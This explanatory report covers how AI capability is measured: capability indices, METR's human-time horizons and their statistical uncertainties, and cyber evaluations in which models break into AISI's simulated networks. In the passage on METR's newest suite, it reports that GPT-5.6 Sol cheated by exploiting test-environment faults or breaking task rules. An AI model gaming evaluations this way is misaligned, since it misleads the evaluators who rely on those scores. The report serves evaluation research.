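A capability index applies the same mathematics to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, treated each benchmark as a single task and used the percentage score in place of the chance of success. It used the two-parameter formula, with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and one capability for each model. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

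Scores from models that have taken more than one benchmark make it possible to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale, even if some models haven't taken every benchmark. As an invented example, suppose all slopes equal 1 and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a harder one. A's ability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's, so the two benchmarks are two units apart. If model B scores 73% on the harder benchmark and never takes the easy one, its ability is one unit above the harder benchmark's difficulty and three units above the easy one's. B is therefore two units more capable than A.

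The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results come in, uses this method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

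The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the data fit equally well if someone shifts every capability and difficulty by the same amount, or stretches them all by the same factor and reduces the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues used one benchmark, WinoGrande, to set both, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's number rose because the scale changed, not because the model improved. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and advises readers to compare models.

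A safety framework could not simply name an index value as its threshold, because the value means little on its own and can change. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's index can shift when other models' results arrive. Relating the scale to a more familiar measure makes it easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, which allows a rough translation into human working time. That translation applies to general capability, not to any particular danger.

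The estimates are again least certain at the hard end of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### Is ability one number?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. It works fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the fitted values account for 81% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

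A single ability score should describe a model better within one benchmark than across several. Li and colleagues tested this with a standard statistical check and found an acceptable or good fit on all five of their benchmarks. But they had already removed questions on which success had little relationship with a model's total score, and those are the questions most likely to depend on some other ability.

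Although *CWE-bench* covers only software repair, different agents lead on different classes of weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and the reverse was true for 17 tasks. Luck accounts for some of these differences, but probably not all.

These differences are a stronger objection to a general index than to a narrow test. Epoch AI says a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly for cyberattacks could cross a cyber threshold while its general index looked unremarkable.

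Like a success curve, an ability estimate depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Bulut separated their effects using the part of the SWE-bench Verified data where several models had run in several scaffolds. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, these shares are rough, and the model's could be anywhere from 54 to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work under more controlled conditions, gave a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4%.

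### Are the attempts independent?

The usual formulas assume that, if a model's ability is known, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls this local independence. Two tasks that depend on the same obscure tool would violate the assumption, because a model that can't use the tool fails both. Repeated attempts at one task can be fitted the same way only if those attempts are also independent.

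The *CWE-bench* results give some reason to doubt the assumption of a single scale with independent attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar success rates, 67% and 64%, so under that assumption they should have mixed results, passing some attempts and failing others, on about the same number of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra did on only 44, because it more often solved a task every time or not at all. A second or third attempt from such an agent adds little information, and counting it as independent evidence makes the results look more precise than they are.

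Keller and colleagues deal with part of this by separating two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions many times gives a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy. Generalised accuracy stays uncertain if the test has few questions, so its margin of error is wider, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalised accuracy. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do in general, so the wider margin is the right one to use.

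For the second question, Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, a family of statistical methods that includes versions of the Rasch model. These give narrower margins of error than simple averages but require more assumptions. NIST argues that the tradeoff is justified because the models also offer ways to check some of those assumptions, and the checks can reveal badly designed questions.

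### Are there enough models?

Human tests usually have many test-takers and relatively few questions, whereas AI tests tend to have far more questions and few models, many of them closely related. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects the estimates by comparing four ways of fitting the formulas. The comparison used results simulated under 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable difficulty estimates, and even unreliable rankings, when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

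In response to this warning, Bulut ran the check that Jiang and colleagues recommend, simulating results with known abilities to see whether the method recovers them. With only about 27 or 54 runs on each simulated leaderboard, the estimates correlated at 0.99 with the true abilities and 0.96 with the true difficulties. That is reassuring about the fitting, but Bulut generated the data from the same formula that the method assumes, so the check doesn't show what happens when real results break the assumptions.

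Testing only a few models weakens estimates of task difficulty more than estimates of model ability. *CWE-bench* estimates each agent's ability from 1,000 attempts, but each task's difficulty from 44 attempts by 11 agents. Measuring how close models are to a threshold requires both estimates, and the evidence is weakest for the difficulty of the hardest tasks.

Linking an old test to a new one is harder still. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined two such links, one based on six models tested on both versions and the other on seven. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, if their abilities were as spread out as those of the existing ones. Deliberately choosing models that cover the whole ability range could reduce that number. With too few shared models, a change of test can be mistaken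 for a change in the pace of progress.

### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The test results alone can't show this. If someone relabels abilities and difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 1, 4 and 9, and changes the formula to match, every predicted chance of success stays the same, but the steps are no longer equal. The even spacing comes from the choice of formula, and only the order of the models stays the same under every such relabelling.

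Defenders of the Rasch model reply that its steps have a definite meaning, because one logit multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task. That claim could be false, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, argues that AI evaluation makes it possible to test. Researchers can observe an AI model's chance of success directly by running it on the same task hundreds of times, whereas a student would remember the question. If the claim is true, two AI models that are one logit apart on easy tasks should also be one logit apart on hard ones. The chapter warns that sampling error and a second dimension of ability can make the results harder to interpret, and that other formulas remain possible.

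Real data don't fully meet this standard. The two-parameter model fitted SWE-bench Verified better than the Rasch model did, which suggests that the gap between two agents varies from task to task. When tasks differ in discrimination, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by a different amount on each task.

Even on a perfect Rasch scale, equal steps mean only that the odds of passing a test task change by the same factor. If a company's models gained one logit a year, their odds of passing each task would rise about 2.7-fold annually. If their chance of passing some critical task started at 1%, it would reach about 3% after one year, 7% after two and 35% after four. Deciding which of these figures is dangerous remains a judgement about risk, as with any required success rate.

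## Can human working time measure difficulty for autonomous work?

Anchoring ties an abstract ability scale to something familiar outside the test, and the best-known anchor is the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used this anchor since March 2025 to track how well models work on their own, mostly at software. Human time predicts fairly well which of METR's tasks models will fail. The time horizon of any particular model is much less certain, and a tenfold increase in human time can raise difficulty a little in one part of the scale and a lot in another.

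### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher or outside expert usually estimates the time.

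Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are fitted separately for each model. The curve resembles the two-parameter formula in item response theory, but it uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, and the steepness β varies by model rather than by task. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from eight to sixteen. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that twenty similar tasks can't dominate the fit.

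The horizon at any success rate *p* follows from the fitted curve:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket equals ¼. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays METR's 2025 figures for GPT-5, which were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio 25/137 is about 0.18, which is ¼ raised to the power 1.23, so 1/β is 1.23 and β is about 0.8. The formula then gives GPT-5's horizon at any other success rate.

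| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 12½ hours |

The top and bottom rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The spread still matters for capability thresholds, because "GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" and "GPT-5 can do half-hour tasks" are both fair summaries of the same curve.

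A horizon measures task length in human working time, not how long a model runs before it stops. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would be quicker. A task also has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as separate one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

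Human working time may predict a model's failures because longer tasks tend to require more actions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that models have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps. That fits the Tower of Hanoi results, where small errors add up over many moves, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. If GPT-5 ran a fixed risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR's fit gives 25. Tasks of equal length seem to differ in difficulty for other reasons too, although part of the gap may come from how METR fits the curve.

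### The old suite reaches its ceiling

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, and the times for the others are estimates.

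Changing the tasks raised some models' horizons and lowered others. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
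| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

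Within weeks, the enlarged suite had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is far longer than any task the model attempted. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

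Newer models made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but could not find one. The same month, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking a task's rules to get a better result. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it used its own tests only to supplement the main evidence, which included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member.

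### Week-long tasks and tests of judgement

METR published a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

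A doubling time of 3.6 months means that the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times under the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025. But 3.6 months (about 110 days) is between the January suite's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new tasks therefore seem to confirm the recent pace rather than show a new acceleration, though such comparisons are loose because a doubling time depends on the year the trend starts from.

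Longer tasks let a test measure more capable models, but it is harder to measure how long they take humans. According to Faisal, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Having several experts each spend a week or more on every task would be very expensive, and some would fail. So at the hard end of the scale, where a threshold is most likely to lie, the "human time" is usually someone's opinion of how long the work would take. Kinniment and colleagues also fit a capability index, which they call the MCI. Such an index can generally rank models without estimates of how long tasks take.

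The update also tests judgement, using tasks whose answers no program can check. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models are improving, however. Faisal writes that a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar" on this task, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". In another task, models do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

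METR had noticed a similar weakness in June. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

These results matter for setting thresholds for AI research. A company that wanted to replace its research staff would need models that can choose promising questions as well as carry out well-specified projects. Human time is also a doubtful measure of difficulty for tasks that depend on judgement. An expert might score a philosophical argument in a few minutes, but the difficulty lies in judging it well, which has little to do with how long it takes. The suite has only a few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will get better at them.

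### How much to trust one model's number

In March 2026 Alexander Barry examined METR's statistical choices in a research note for the organization, shortly after it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry tried other reasonable ways of calculating the horizons, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the task suite.

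| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because crediting the model with successes it didn't achieve shortens its 50% horizon, the headline figure. On METR's curve, success is almost certain for very short tasks. When a model makes careless errors on a few of them, the best fit is a shallower curve, which crosses 80% earlier and 50% later. With perfect results on short tasks, the curve becomes steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

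The row for public tasks mostly reflects a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these problems, and Barry sees the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter.

Barry's correction for errors in the human times is rougher. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but Barry considers any reduction from 0% to 60% possible.

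Nearly all the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, but most stayed inside METR's wide intervals. The last row of the table is only just inside, since the interval begins at 5.3 hours. Barry still thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the formula.

In a later reanalysis of only the human times, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats each human time as exactly known and ignores the people who failed. Failures matter because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Taking them into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Barry's correction changes the horizons in the opposite direction, so neither is a good reason on its own to move METR's figures up or down.

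ErnestScribbler also considers what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. The horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The two results are consistent. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the trend on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing slope. The slope changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened because more skilled people may have done the harder tasks, which can't be checked with METR's published data. If they did, the people who did the easy tasks would have needed longer than the recorded times to do the long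 ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. This is plausible, since METR says the people it hires for software tasks have more experience than those it hires for machine learning and cybersecurity.

A developer that decided to act when models could do a week of expert work would need to know the level of the line as well as its slope, even if the slope were reliable. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon corresponds to a little over four months of progress.

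### Is a tenfold jump always the same size?

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. If so, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 models and 228 tasks.

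They replaced the straight line with a curve that can bend anywhere, as long as longer tasks never become easier on average. All 26 models share the same curve. In their fuller version, a kind of Rasch model, each task also has its own difficulty, estimated from the models' results, and human time predicts that difficulty only approximately. Two hour-long tasks can then differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family can be harder or easier as a group.

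The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is scarcely harder for a model than a two-minute one. A small improvement therefore lets a model that can do the shorter tasks do most of the longer ones, and its horizon rises sharply. Difficulty rises again from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold gain in horizon over that range takes a much larger improvement. Nguyen and Fithian find that a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ little in their chances of success at tasks of any length.

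To check that the bend wasn't an accident of fitting, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. On average, the new curve predicted these results better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. Some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, but for most individual models the difference could still be due to chance. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch matters more for interpreting the chart's history than for estimating what the newest of these models can do.

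Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they find that METR's chart may show something slightly different from task length. They rescaled the abilities from their Rasch-type model to minutes, and the result almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's straight line had in effect smoothed out the leap across the flat stretch. The chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where it misstates the length of task a model can do.

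They also checked whether a model's repeated attempts at a task agree. If the attempts were independent, with the chances of success that METR's type of curve predicts, they would all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases. That figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. In the data, this happens in 83% of cases, so models are more predictable on a given task than the curve implies. Something about the task other than its length decides the result, and does so the same way nearly every time.

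METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate at around two hours therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't, rather than an even chance on each task. An attacker free to choose among many targets might gain more than one who kept retrying the same target, because the model would succeed every time on some of them. Since repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version gives them less weight than METR's formula would.

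The flat stretch covers tasks much shorter than those that would worry a safety team today. But Nguyen and Fithian note that tasks longer than the current ones could include another flat region, or a steep one, and that a straight-line fit wouldn't detect either. If difficulty hardly rose between one week and ten weeks of human work, a model that could do one-week tasks would need only a modest improvement to do ten-week tasks. If difficulty rose sharply, a year of normal progress might not produce the tenfold gain in horizon that the trend implies. A developer could check for such regions by estimating the difficulty of long tasks from models' results, provided that some models pass them and others fail.

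### Where human time is a poor guide

A time horizon makes sense only if models succeed clearly less often on tasks that take humans longer. Nguyen and Fithian point to two cases where this relationship is weak. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, in work for METR, found a low correlation between human time and models' success on video-understanding tasks. In 2026, Matthias Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted models' success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

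METR's formula shows why this is damaging. Suppose two models each have a 50% horizon of one hour, one with a normal steepness of 0.8 and the other with a steepness of 0.2, because human time barely predicts its results. If both improve slightly and pass 60% of one-hour tasks, the first model's horizon rises to 1 hour 40 minutes and the second's to more than 7½ hours. Both models make the same small gain on one-hour tasks, but the second's horizon grows much more because its curve is shallower.

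Even where human time is a good measure of difficulty, each field needs its own measurements, and researchers have measured horizons separately for cyberattack. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, because models compare much better with people at some tasks than at others. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points. A week-long horizon in software is therefore no evidence of a week-long horizon in a field such as laboratory work.

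Nguyen and Fithian suggest that something other than human time may sometimes be the best anchor, for instance in robotics. Their test of a possible anchor is to estimate each task's difficulty from models' results, plot it against the anchor, and see whether the relationship is strong and equally steep throughout. This test is incomplete because it assumes that the tasks represent real work, that one number describes a model's ability, and that the anchor is well measured. The last assumption is doubtful for METR's longest tasks. Experts supplied the times for 29% of the 228 tasks because METR couldn't get valid times from people attempting them.

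Difficulty can also be used to estimate human working time. BRIDGE, a method for inferring human working time from models' results, uses tasks with known human times to link difficulty to time, then estimates times for other tasks from their difficulty. This is useful for long tasks because running several models usually costs far less than paying several experts for a week. The method works badly where difficulty barely changes as human time increases. In METR's data, a task at that difficulty could take a person 2 minutes or 30, and the models' results alone aren't enough to determine which. For a task harder than any that people have been timed on, the estimate is an extrapolation. Inferred times also can't be used to test whether human time predicts difficulty, because they are calculated from difficulty.

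## What have difficulty-ordered tests shown in cybersecurity?

Evaluators have ordered cyberattack tasks by human working time, years of experience, predicted difficulty and number of steps. Models have improved quickly on all these scales, and have solved some of the hardest tests soon after researchers built them. The results rank models fairly well, but are much less reliable for showing how far a model is from a capability threshold, partly because a model's time horizon can grow three- to sevenfold when testers let it process more tokens.

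### The hardest network so far

One of the newest results comes from Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and work through on its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that this range has stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

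These scores separate the models but don't show how far apart they are. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also hard to interpret, because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges.

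The two successful models still differ in time and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was nearly three times as fast, an improvement that success rates don't measure.

A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, which made the test easier. Even so, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for these models. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. The next version will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

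Harder ranges can still help compare models below the very top. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

### Difficulty predicted in advance

The security-testing company Irregular uses a different scale, grouping challenges by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 such challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

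| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Only the Elite group clearly fits Irregular's predicted order of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the other three groups, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Chance may explain some of this, but the challenges also have no planted flaws, so their designers had to predict how hard it would be to find weaknesses that nobody may have found before. A report that a model had "reached Hard" on this scale would be misleading, since Medium was the more difficult level for GPT-6 Astra.

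GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges but succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest range. Each team defined its top level by its own idea of what is hard, and treating either level as a capability threshold would require a separate argument.

The meaning of "hard" also changes within one company's work. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows that average success on an earlier hard tier stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. The averages covered the best models available at each time, running in different scaffolds, so better scaffolds may account for part of the rise.

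A single cyber score can also hide uneven progress. On Irregular's shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two areas, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the third, evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model.

### Counting linked steps

Testers can measure the difficulty of AISI's two earlier ranges by counting the linked steps in each attack. The Last Ones, a company network, has 32 steps, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system, has 7. Testers can also record how far a model gets even if it never finishes.

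*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the scenario The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Performance also improved with larger token budgets, and each tenfold increase brought a similar gain, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

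The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps. Within months, models were completing all 32. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version of Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

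Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences reliably. Two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had done it before.

The steps also differ in how long they take. The best early run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full range. That is an average of 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the full range would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

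Step counts are even less useful for comparing one range with another. Mythos Preview found the seven-step range harder, just as models that can solve long puzzles fail some much shorter ones. As in Tower of Hanoi, small error rates add up over many steps. A model that had to complete 32 steps without retrying any would have a 19% chance of finishing if it were 95% reliable at each step, and a 52% chance if it were 98% reliable. In real runs the model can recover from mistakes, so the effect is probably smaller.

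AISI notes that a model may stall partway through a test because it lacks the security skill needed for that step or because it is generally weak at sustaining a long plan. Testers still have to work out which, since the two causes have different implications for a cyber threshold. Better planning in the next general-purpose model could remove the second without any new security training.

### Experience and expert time

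Two ranges are too few to estimate a time horizon, so AISI uses its "narrow" suite, a larger set of self-contained tasks that test skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses. It has ordered these tasks by how much experience people need to complete them and by how long they take.

The experience scale has four levels. In a 70-task subset of the suite, AISI assigns 18 tasks to technical people with little security knowledge, 25 to apprentices with about one to three years' experience, 19 to practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 to experts with more than ten. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task. The levels are easy to understand but loosely defined. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*,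 for example, describes an apprentice as having less than a year's experience. Experience also measures the knowledge a task requires, which may have little to do with how long the task takes.

To measure time horizons, AISI instead rates each task by how long a cyber expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's 80% horizon with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

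In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it didn't depend on one unusual result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

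The jump was hard to measure because these models had nearly reached the suite's ceiling. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI had few timed human results for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed the cap.

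An 80% horizon is well defined only if testers have tasks long enough that the model's success rate falls below 80%. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve 80% of all tasks of this length would have a 26% chance of solving all six in a random sample (0.8⁶).

Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. It kept the cap so that it could measure horizons and compare newer models with older ones, but the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

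### From a hobby project to Lyptus Research

The other main set of time-horizon estimates for cybersecurity began as a hobby project. In mid-2025 the software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five collections. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software, and the horizon was doubling about every five months.

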